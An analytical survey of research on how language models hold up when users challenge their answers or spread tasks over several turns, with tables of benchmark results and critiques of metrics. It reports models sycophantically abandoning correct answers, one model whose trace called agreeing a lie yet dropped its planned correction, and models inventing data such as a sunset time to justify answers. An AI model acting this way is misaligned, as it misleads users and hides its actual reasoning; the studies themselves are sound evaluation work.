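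The order of the opening statements also affected how often ChatGPT failed. In arithmetic, it failed 36% of debates when its solution came first and 12% when the user's did. On logical deduction problems the effect was reversed, and it failed 13% when its solution came first and 64% when the user's did. ChatGPT's opening solution was the same in both orders, so its quality can't explain the difference.

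Low confidence doesn't explain the failures either. Wang and colleagues sampled nine more solutions to each problem, and ChatGPT still failed on 35% of the arithmetic problems where all nine were right. Nine right answers are weaker evidence that its reasoning was good, because a model can reach all nine by the same shortcut.

Wang and colleagues read 30 of the failed arithmetic debates. ChatGPT gave in to the user in half of them, argued about a minor point while missing the serious error in 30%, and misunderstood the user in 20%. In one of these misunderstandings, it told the user that three eighths of 40 televisions is "15, not 25", although 25 was its own correct answer and 15 was the user's wrong one. That looks more like losing track of the argument than like politeness. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers train models to admit mistakes the models don't understand, so the models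 learn to apologize in response to the wording of a complaint.

### Arguing against itself

Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, made the dispute part of the test. His method, SIEV, borrows three stages from the philosophical tradition of dialectics:

1. **Thesis.** The model answers a question and gives its reasoning.
2. **Antithesis.** A second copy of the model criticizes the answer and proposes another. The prompt tells it to do this even if it thinks the answer is correct.
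3. **Synthesis.** The first copy receives the criticism, which the prompt describes as help from another agent, and an instruction to "update your answer".

The synthesis score, *p*, is the accuracy of the final answers. The opposition rate, *c*, is the share of questions on which the second copy gave a different answer from the first. Abbasloo combines them into a dialectic score,

*DS* = *p* × (λ + (1 − λ)*c*^γ),

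where λ sets how much of the score doesn't depend on opposition, and γ sets how quickly the rest grows with it. He uses λ = 0.7 and γ = 1. For GPT-5-chat on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, *p* is 56.2% and *c* is 85.2%, so the score is 56.2 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.852), or 53.7.

The table gives his results for 21 models on GSM8K and MMLU, the broad test of academic subjects. All figures are percentages except the dialectic score, which is out of 100.

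| Model | GSM8K: first answer | GSM8K: after dispute | GSM8K: opposition rate | GSM8K: dialectic score | MMLU: first answer | MMLU: after dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 75.8 |
| o1 | 96.5 | 82.7 | 97.0 | 82.0 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.8 | 81.6 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 88.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 77.5 | 92.2 | 86.7 |
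| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.2 | 89.5 | 51.9 | 76.6 | 85.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 73.5 | 90.1 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.9 | 80.1 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 89.3 | 79.0 |
| o3-mini | 96.1 | 91.6 | 29.4 | 72.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.9 | 84.2 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 86.5 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3 | 75.3 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 86.6 | 73.8 |
| o4-mini | 96.5 | 69.4 | 94.9 | 68.4 | 88.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.1 | 68.2 | 88.7 | 73.2 |
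| Phi-4 | 94.2 | 84.5 | 35.2 | 68.1 | 82.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 65.7 | 84.9 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.8 | 84.4 | 15.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.3 | 59.6 | 78.7 | 55.8 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 55.5 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4 | 56.2 | 85.2 | 53.7 | 88.2 | 50.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 86.1 | 55.9 | 63.8 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 41.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.4 | 40.2 | 50.0 | 34.5 | 67.7 | 35.2 |

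Every model lost accuracy on both tests. On GSM8K, GPT-5-chat and o3 started less than a point apart, but GPT-5-chat fell by 40 points and o3 by 3.5. Abbasloo concludes that highly accurate models can still have fragile reasoning.

That conclusion goes further than the scores support. The synthesis score counts right answers after a dispute the model was told to stage, and nobody graded the arguments at any point. A program that ignored the criticism and repeated its first answer would lose no accuracy, so it would do better than all 21 models without integrating any opposing views. Abbasloo acknowledges that he evaluates synthesis by correctness, and that a synthesis can be coherent but wrong, or correct but incoherent.

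The instruction "update your answer" also suggests that the answer needs changing, so a model can abandon a right answer just by following its prompt. Repeating the test with "keep or change your answer" would show how much of the loss comes from the original wording.

Another problem is that the dialectic score rewards a model for producing an opposing answer. About 95% of first answers on GSM8K are right, so nearly every opposing answer is wrong. The model o3-mini had the second-highest accuracy after the dispute but only the ninth-highest dialectic score, because its second copy usually agreed with its first. A model with a low opposition rate can also still give way readily when it is opposed. GPT-5-nano lost 10.4 points of accuracy with opposition on only 15.5% of the questions, a net loss equal to two thirds of the disputed questions. The ratio is about 47% for GPT-5-chat and about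 4% for o3.

When Abbasloo had other models write the criticism, GPT-5's accuracy after the dispute rose by 5 to 14 points, so the score depends on the critic as well as the model defending its answer.

### Disputes that go on for many turns

In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged right answers to multiple-choice questions eight times in a row. The challenges included a bare "Are you sure?", rudeness, a claim of expertise, an appeal to majority opinion, and the suggestion of a wrong option. In their consistency score, each round has less than half the weight of the round before, so losing the right answer in the first round lowers the score more than losing it in all the later rounds combined.

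Initial accuracy was a poor guide to consistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 85% of the questions correctly at first and GPT-4o answered 78%, but Claude kept about 74% of its right answers in later rounds and GPT-4o kept about 91% (average accuracy in later rounds divided by initial accuracy). GPT-4o's accuracy under challenge also depended on how the system message described the user, averaging 71% with no description and 64% when the message described a friendly user.

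Li, Krishnan and Padman, three of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with nine reasoning models in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026). Eight were more consistent than GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 kept 99% of its right answers on average. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, with 95% of its answers right, but kept only 86% of them.

The researchers also sorted the failures by cause and attributed half of them to "self-doubt" and "social conformity". But these labels largely follow the type of message that came before the change, so we can learn little from them about why the models changed their answers. For example, a change after "Are you sure?" counts as self-doubt, and one after an appeal to majority opinion counts as conformity. Five of the eight messages belong to these two categories. If we leave out failures attributed to fatigue, the two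 categories account for 61% of the rest, about what we'd expect if all eight messages worked equally well.

A determined person can push harder than eight fixed messages do. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who holds a false belief and argues for it over as many as 25 turns, responding to each reply with a new one-sentence challenge. It chose from 24 tactics, 23 of which were kinds of fallacy. The test used 100 questions that assume something factually false and 100 that assume a stereotype. A tested model "collapsed" if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, so a partial concession didn't count. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each of the four commercial models had collapsed by a given turn.

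| Model | False fact: 5 turns | False fact: 10 turns | False fact: 25 turns | Stereotype: 5 turns | Stereotype: 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 questions per model that the model got wrong in its first reply. On the rest, the model first answered correctly and later gave up the right answer. A five-turn test would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses. The user's ability to adapt also mattered, since DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed in only 20% of five-turn conversations when the challenges came from fixed scripts.

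Some of the increase over time could come from mistakes by the judge, Claude Sonnet 5. A conversation ended at the first reply the judge called a collapse, so a longer conversation gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. A human reader disagreed with the judge on 7 of 50 replies about false facts. These disagreements are too few to explain collapse rates above 90%, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

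Tang and colleagues also looked at the reasoning traces of models whose traces are visible. When these models gave in, the correct position was still in the trace in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro had correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. When it gave in at turn 12, its trace described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

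### Weak reasoning or deference

A later concession can't make an earlier argument unsound. Greta's 66 brownies minus 18 still leave 48, whatever ChatGPT agreed to afterwards. A concession is at most indirect evidence that the first argument was weak, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often models concede when their arguments are unsound than when they are sound.

Suppose that a share *u* of right answers have unsound arguments, and that a model yields on a share *a* of these and a share *b* of the soundly argued ones. Among the answers it gives up, the share with unsound arguments is

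*ua* / (*ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*).

With invented values of 10% for *u*, 60% for *a* and 40% for *b*, the result is about 14%, so learning that the model yielded barely changes our estimate of its first argument. If *b* were 5%, the result would be 57%, and yielding would be a useful warning that the first argument was unsound. None of these studies measured *a* or *b*, because none graded the first arguments for soundness before disputing them.

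The case that models give up right answers out of deference, or sycophancy, rests partly on the SPINE traces. A model that still has the right position in its trace hasn't simply forgotten it. However, a trace may mention a fact only to dismiss it, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. SPINE also tests facts and stereotypes rather than derivations. A person can know that traffic lights don't weigh cars without being able to prove it, so we learn little about their reasoning if they give up that fact.

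Kim and Khashabi (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, and used one model's reasoning to challenge the other's. In one version, the challenge came as a follow-up in the conversation. In another, the model saw both answers side by side in a single prompt and had to choose the more accurate one. The opposing argument was the same in both versions, so any difference in the results must come from how it was presented.

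When the first answer was right, the eight models switched to the wrong one 45% of the time on average after a follow-up, and chose the wrong one about 31% of the time in the side-by-side version. The figures were 80% and 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 24% and 13% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini chose the wrong answer less often after a follow-up (27%) than in the side-by-side version (36%).

Being challenged in conversation usually made the models more likely to give up a right answer, but many would have chosen the wrong argument even without the challenge. Those errors show a weakness in reasoning, though not necessarily in the model's own original argument, since a model can write a sound derivation and still fail to find the flaw in someone else's. Such failures are probably more common here than usual because the questions came from cases where models disagreed.

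The wording of the challenge had an even larger effect. When the follow-up gave a rival answer without a reason and asked the models to assess it, they gave up 16% of their right answers. When it was just "The answer should be C", or whichever letter applied, they gave up 76%. A full argument for the wrong answer persuaded them only 45% of the time. Weakness in the models' first arguments does not easily explain this, although a model might reasonably take "The answer should be C" as a correction from someone with an answer key.

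However, there is some evidence that models give way more often when their argument is the weaker one. Kim and Khashabi had another language model rate the quality of both arguments in 319 disputes on a 25-point scale. When the tested model held its position, its own argument was better by 2.6 points on average, and when it gave way, the challenger's was better by 0.9. But the sample mixed right and wrong first answers, so part of this pattern may only show that wrong answers came with worse arguments and were more likely to change.

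On this evidence, whether a model gives up a right answer when challenged is a poor measure of how soundly it argued for that answer. A substantial part of the yielding comes from deference, and another part from difficulty judging the opposing argument. Faulty first arguments may also contribute, but nobody has measured how much. Standing firm is equally ambiguous, since a model can keep an answer it can't justify.

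### A test that could separate them

Models may abandon right answers because their first arguments were weak or because they defer to the user. To tell which, researchers would first have to grade the arguments behind a set of right answers and keep both sound and unsound ones. They would then test each argument against the same objection in two settings, once with a user raising the objection in the conversation and once with the argument and objection side by side in a new conversation, without saying which one the model wrote. If weak arguments are the cause, the model should yield mostly when its argument was unsound, and should still do so in the new conversation. If deference is the cause, it should yield about as often on sound arguments as on unsound ones, and most of the yielding should disappear in the new conversation.

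The objections would have to vary too. Some should identify a real flaw, some should be plausible but false, and some should give no reason. A neutral request to reconsider would show how often answers change without any objection. The prompt should leave the model free to keep its answer, which SIEV's prompt does not do.

The test would also need wrong first answers, or a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) includes both right and wrong first answers, and counts right-to-wrong changes separately from wrong-to-right ones. But its prompts call for invented support in both cases, including made-up citations for the correct answer. A model that accepts such a citation ends up with the right answer for a bad reason, so a test of soundness would have to use genuine corrections.

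Finally, blind graders would have to judge the argument both before and after the dispute to find out whether a model that kept its answer had repeated a faulty argument or used a good objection to repair it.

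## When the task itself is spread over several turns

In most of the experiments so far, the follow-up came after the model had seen the whole problem. A user can also reveal a problem bit by bit, so that each message may change the right answer. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues created such conversations by splitting existing test problems into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions one at a time his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. After the fourth message, three hours is a reasonable answer. The fifth changes it to five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

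If a model still answers "three hours" at the end, it has failed to revise its answer after receiving a new fact. That answer did follow from the earlier messages, and nobody asked the model to check or defend its reasoning. This design therefore measures how well a model pieces together a task given across several messages.

### The same task whole and in pieces

Laban and colleagues prepared 600 tasks of six kinds: school arithmetic, Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. Fifteen models received the tasks in three forms: whole, split into pieces and given as a single list, and split into pieces spread over a conversation. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in the conversations, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit. With ten runs of each task, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

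The average score was 39% lower, in relative terms, in conversation than with the whole task. On the arithmetic problems, average accuracy fell from about 87% to 60%. Models given the pieces in a single list scored 95% as well as with the original wording, so cutting up the tasks explains little of the loss. Scoring even favoured the conversations, because each one ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, before it could abandon that answer as models often do when users repeatedly tell them to think again.

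Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into two pieces was enough to cause a loss. But those two GPT models lost nothing on a translation task, where each message added two sentences and left the earlier ones unchanged.

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into lower aptitude and lower reliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs of the same task, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so they conclude that the models mainly became less reliable.

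However, answers to four of the six kinds of task are scored only as right or wrong, and on these a model needs just two right answers in ten runs for perfect aptitude. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it sees the whole task at once, but in only five when it gets the task in pieces. Its accuracy halves, but its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The measure counts a loss of accuracy as unreliability unless the model fails almost every run. It does show that a model that fails in one conversation may succeed in another, and Laban and colleagues advise users to start again with all the information in one message.

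### Newer models and interruptions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight newer models on Intent-Eval, a set of 414 tasks adapted from the same collection. In one problem, the model must calculate what a chef spends on four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. The simplest version gives these facts in pieces. A second version adds two clarifying questions, such as why the number of bags matters. In a third, the user suggests changing the number of bags to 2 and then rejects the idea. The answer is $300 in all three versions. The table gives average accuracy over the eight models, in percent.

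| Tasks | One prompt | In pieces | In pieces, with clarifying questions | In pieces, with a rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| Code | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 65.0 |
| Database queries | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 |
| Tool calls | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| All tasks | 91.7 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 47.4 |

Spreading the task over several turns lowered scores by 36.3 percentage points, and the clarifying questions lowered them by another 4.4. These questions resemble neutral follow-ups, although they can arrive before the problem is complete. They lowered arithmetic scores by only about 2 points, and more than half of their overall effect came from three models' results on code, where the questions were about the required name of a function. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, fell from 99% to 68% on code. So 4.4 points is not a general estimate of the effect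 of asking a model to explain itself.

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash kept at least 85% accuracy on code in every version of the conversation, including one in which the user changed a requirement. But they scored only 43% and 36% on database queries when the task was split over several turns.

Five of the eight models, ranging from a fairly small open model to Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks. Scores this close would be surprising if each model lost track of the information in its own way. Something in the conversations or the scoring may have held them all back. If so, the 36-point loss overstates how badly the models handle scattered information.

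Scores were 8.1 points lower when the user proposed a change to the problem and then dropped it than when the problem was only split across turns. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user proposed raising Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then dropped the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and found a difference of $8 instead of $6. Its argument was unsound because the arithmetic followed from a false premise. A rejected change also lowered scores by 7.5 points when everything was in one prompt, so most of the drop seems to come from mentioning the change, and little from the number of turns.

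### Reasoning inside a dialogue

Models can also do worse in conversation when they have all the facts before the question arrives. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models 800 problems on travel topics such as ticket prices, train times and walking routes. Each problem appeared once by itself and once as the last question in a conversation with a travel assistant, with the same data available. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems and substantially lower in the dialogues.

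The researchers had written the assistant's earlier messages in advance, so the models weren't building on their own mistakes. To find the cause, Kartáč and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Scores rose when they merged the user's requests into one turn and fell when they added a few turns to the isolated problems. Removing the software tools from the prompt often raised scores, while instructions to act as an assistant lowered them for about half the models. The models also wrote shorter replies in the dialogues, even without an instruction to be brief.

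Kartáč and colleagues also read the replies, so their study comes closer than the others to examining the reasoning. In dialogue, models tended to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, sometimes with invented data. One problem asked for the last train that would arrive before sunset, which was at 7:57 p.m. according to the prompt. When given the problem on its own, the model gave the correct departure time, 5:59 p.m. In the dialogue, it recommended a train arriving at 9:27 p.m. and said sunset was at 9:20 p.m. The invented sunset time contradicts the prompt and doesn't support the answer either, because the train would arrive seven minutes after it.

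Other models multiplied a price by the discount instead of the share left to pay. Kartáč and colleagues suggest that reasoning models could avoid some of these errors by writing out a reasoning trace before replying, but consider these models too slow and expensive for this kind of assistant. They describe ways the reasoning fails, but don't report how often correct answers came with faulty reasoning.

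*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from ordinary chat. Each later question made sense by itself, and another model had written the earlier replies. A judge model compared each tested model's reply in the conversation with the same model's reply to the question asked alone. For nine of the ten models, the judge preferred the reply from the conversation less than half the time. However, the judge rated general quality, so the replies may have been worse in ways unrelated to reasoning.

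### Putting the facts back into one prompt

If conversation causes a failure, the model should succeed when it gets the same facts all at once. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users whose requirements develop over a conversation. In one scenario, a bakery owner with two part-time employees gradually adds early deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, then asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model has to point out that the bakery can't do all this. Nine models each passed between 43% and 60% of the 490 scenarios.

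In a follow-up experiment with four models, the researchers took 320 conversations that had consistently failed and put everything the user had said into one prompt. Half then passed. They did the same with conversations that had passed, to check whether the single prompt caused failures of its own.

| What the scenario requires | Failures that passed in one prompt | Passes that still passed in one prompt |
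|---|---|---|
| Tracking constraints as they change | 81% | 91% |
| Combining constraints from different turns | 78% | 92% |
| Letting a hard rule override a preference | 55% | 73% |
| Noticing that a plan has outgrown the user's means | 34% | 55% |
| Reopening a decision before carrying out a plan | 2% | 14% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the models could do the task and that the conversation made it harder. But in the last two, the single prompt also turned many passes into failures, including 19 of the 22 passes in the last row. These models struggle to notice that a plan no longer makes sense, even when they have all the facts at once.

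### Building on early assumptions

Laban and colleagues suggest that models answer too soon, fill the gaps with guesses, and then treat those guesses as part of the task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, describe a related tendency to stick to earlier reasoning after new information has made it out of date. They had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the model's previous reply. The two were usually very similar, to about the same degree whether the final answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o also traced 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies rather than to new mistakes in the last turn.

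This evidence has limits. Some similarity is natural because most of the task stays the same from one turn to the next. The researchers relied on GPT-4o's judgment of what caused an error rather than testing the cause experimentally, and the models they trained and tested were small.

A stronger test is to change the conversation and see whether the answer changes. Laban and colleagues added a final message that repeated all the pieces of the task. GPT-4o's average score on four kinds of task rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when it received the pieces in one list with no earlier conversation. The model had all the facts together in both cases, so the earlier conversation seems to account for the remaining 14 points.

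Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the whole task at once, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so luck may explain some of the improvements.

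The two results are compatible if a single bad reply can spoil a conversation while most replies do little harm. But even without the model's earlier replies, the facts are still spread over several messages, so inertia probably explains only part of the loss.

The initial error may also be a misunderstanding of the user. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such misunderstandings are the root of models' difficulties in these conversations, rather than a lack of ability. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." If the assistant records this as "before 6 p.m.", it rules out the right flight from then on. Their method estimates which recorded requirement is most likely to be wrong, then checks or removes it. It needed 46% to 79% fewer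 extra turns to recover than the best alternative they tested.

### Lower accuracy and unmeasured soundness

Apart from the replies that Kartáč and colleagues read, these experiments almost entirely concern the final response, so soundness is largely unmeasured. The soundness rate can't exceed accuracy, though, because only right answers count toward it. In the Intent-Eval arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from about 94% on whole problems to 64% when they were spread over several turns. The soundness rate must have fallen too if more than about 68% (64/94) of the right answers to the whole problems had sound arguments, which seems likely for school arithmetic.

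The share of right answers with sound arguments could have risen or fallen. A model that finally answers five hours in the snowball problem may have recalculated the rate properly, or it may have guessed by adding two hours to its old answer. But spreading the task over several turns could also eliminate mostly the right answers that had weak arguments, leaving a higher share of sound ones. Grading the arguments would show which happened, but many of these tasks would need a different prompt, because a database query or a tool call can be correct without any written argument.

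## What happens when people ask the questions

In most experiments so far, the follow-ups came from a fixed script or another model. A person can base each question on the last reply, as automated interviewers also do. But a person who wants a sound argument also has to judge whether the model's argument is sound.

### Rating every reply

In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied people questioning models that are now several generations old. Participants, from undergraduates to professors, tried to prove undergraduate-level statements with a model's help and could send it up to 20 messages. They then rated each reply from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and for helpfulness. They used InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on different problems, without knowing which model was which. The study collected 25 sets of responses,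 with a total of 261 exchanges.

Ratings of correctness and helpfulness were closely correlated (0.83) but sometimes diverged. One GPT-4 reply scored 2 for correctness, meaning it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named a theorem the proof needed. Other replies were entirely correct but too long-winded to help much.

Some participants gave wrong replies full marks for correctness on problems they doubted they could solve alone. No outside expert checked the ratings. The high correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings may therefore partly reflect that people find a reply helpful when they believe it.

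After the first reply, participants more often corrected the model or asked why it had taken a step. The model sometimes kept apologizing and repeating the mistake, a pattern Collins and colleagues call "frustration cycles". Ratings tended to fall as conversations went on, but people often stopped once they had a good reply, so the longer conversations included more of the problems the model couldn't solve. The drop in ratings therefore doesn't show that the questions made the replies worse.

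*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) had already found that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do with it. The study collected 1,015 records of people using four models, including three versions of GPT-3, for tasks such as answering questions and solving crosswords. The model that scored worst alone sometimes did as well as the others, or better, when people used it. But for question answering, the study measured people's accuracy and opinions, not the soundness of the model's arguments, and a person can get a right answer by ignoring a model's bad reasoning.

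### What experts found by probing

Collins and colleagues also had three mathematicians question GPT-4 more freely. William Hart asked it to prove that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))).

One approach is to remove the roots one at a time. Since 3² = 1 + 2 × 4, the next root has to equal 4, and since 4² = 1 + 3 × 5, the one after that has to equal 5. Hart suggested working backwards like this to look for a pattern. GPT-4 tried it but got the algebra wrong every time. A single-shot test would have recorded only a failed proof, but the hint showed that the model was limited by its school algebra even when it had a workable approach.

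Wenda Li asked GPT-4 to prove that a random quantity has a chance of at most 1/*k*² of lying *k* or more standard deviations from its mean, for any positive *k*. This is Chebyshev's inequality, and GPT-4's proof was circular because it began by saying that Chebyshev's inequality applied. Li then asked whether the proof held for several values of *k*. GPT-4 answered correctly, recognizing that the derivation fails for √2 − 2, which is negative. Li saw this as evidence of some understanding beyond memorization. But correct answers about particular values can't fix a circular proof, so these follow-ups tested whether GPT-4 understood the conditions more than whether its argument was sound.

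Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, found that when GPT-4 had to construct an example, it usually stated one and then justified it, often with obvious errors. Asking it to describe a strategy first helped a little, but not enough to change his overall assessment.

### Longer conversations and wrong answers

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who consulted a model on difficult multiple-choice questions did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025). On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On reading comprehension, the averages did not differ significantly in either dataset.

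The pattern on factual questions could arise even if asking the model more questions did no harm, because people can both ask more and answer wrongly when a question is hard. For example, people might send 3 messages on each of 100 easy questions and get 90 right, and send 7 on each of 100 hard ones and get 50 right. The right answers would then average 4.4 messages and the wrong ones 6.3, even though the number of messages had no effect within either group. Recchia and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have answered directly when they knew the answer and relied on the model when they didn't. Researchers could measure the effect of questioning itself by assigning the number of turns at random.

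Recchia and colleagues then ran a new experiment with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects few participants would know much about. Each of 192 people asked GPT-3.5 about four two-choice questions. The model had got exactly three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. In the instructions, the researchers recommended techniques such as asking about specific facts and restarting the conversation to look for contradictions.

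People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. When the model was wrong, they avoided its answer in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that they answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model was right, so they rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

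In 20 of the 72 escapes, the model argued for the right answer this time. Another 12 involved prior knowledge, an outside source, a mistake in entering the answer or no useful information from the model. In the remaining 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. These cases are good evidence that questioning can expose an unreliable answer. But a person who stops trusting one of two options can choose the other without a sound argument for it.

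In a second study, 106 people read GPT-4's answers and reasoning on 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who worked without AI averaged 73%. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An incorrect argument usually contains some true statements, and confirming those can make the whole argument seem more reliable than it is.

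### Spotting errors in an explanation

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 students to compare explanations of ten digital circuit design problems by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The students knew which model had written each explanation. No model matched the official solution to any of the first seven problems, but students accepted an incorrect reply in 68% of their judgments on those problems.

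That percentage is hard to interpret. For each problem, students could mark one reply correct, the other, both or neither. When both are wrong, three of the four choices accept at least one incorrect reply, so choosing at random would produce a rate of 75%. Another model graded the replies against the official solutions and gave no partial credit. On two problems, the models designed circuits that performed the requested function but didn't use the required connections, and some students may have accepted these circuits because they worked.

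The students didn't question the models, but Thota and colleagues did on the first problem. The circuit counts 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and returns to 0, whereas GPT had treated it as an ordinary counter that goes up by one. When questioned, GPT replied that it didn't know some of the connections. It derived the official sequence only after the researchers gave it the answer, so this is weak evidence that the questions improved its reasoning. Gemini objected that the diagram didn't specify the timing needed to get that sequence.

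How an explanation is displayed can also affect whether people find its errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates explanations of school arithmetic problems, some with planted mistakes. One group read plain text. The others could use buttons to step through the reasoning, shown as highlighted text, simple code or a diagram.

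| Display | Correct verdicts on the explanation | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten explanations each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten would have scored 90% on the verdicts, better than any group's average. The last column is more informative, because students had to find the mistake. The interactive displays also added summaries and colour coding, so the buttons may not have caused the improvement. None of these displays let students ask the model a question. Undergraduates could probably have solved these problems themselves, so the results may not carry over to arguments that readers don't know how to check.

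### Proofs repaired in dialogue

Recent reports by experts show that questioning can help produce or repair a difficult proof. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), an AI agent estimating an algorithm's running time simplified *m* log *n* to roughly *m*, using a notation that ignores logarithms of the main quantity. Simplifying *n* log *n* to *n* is valid in this notation, but the logarithm of a different quantity can be too large to ignore. If *n* is 2^*m*, for example, then *m* log₂ *n* equals *m*². The agent corrected the derivation after a mathematician pointed out the error.

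In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes working on a problem with the model while giving it almost no mathematical guidance. The problem concerns a set of *k* whole numbers and all the sums of *h* of them, with repeats allowed. Mel Nathanson had asked how large the original numbers must be to obtain each possible count of different sums. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a construction in which the numbers grow exponentially with *k*. The model looked for one with only polynomial growth for each fixed *h*, and after about 14 minutes reported that a proof seemed possible but a few technical statements still needed checking. Gowers asked it to check them, and it did so in nine minutes. Rajagopal read the resulting paper and judged it almost certainly correct, both line by line and in its ideas.

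The neutral request to check the statements led to steps that the argument had lacked, but the model had already identified what was missing. Rajagopal had also asked, through Gowers, whether sets of much smaller numbers could imitate part of his construction. That question may have pointed the model toward the central idea, so the exchange included some expert guidance.

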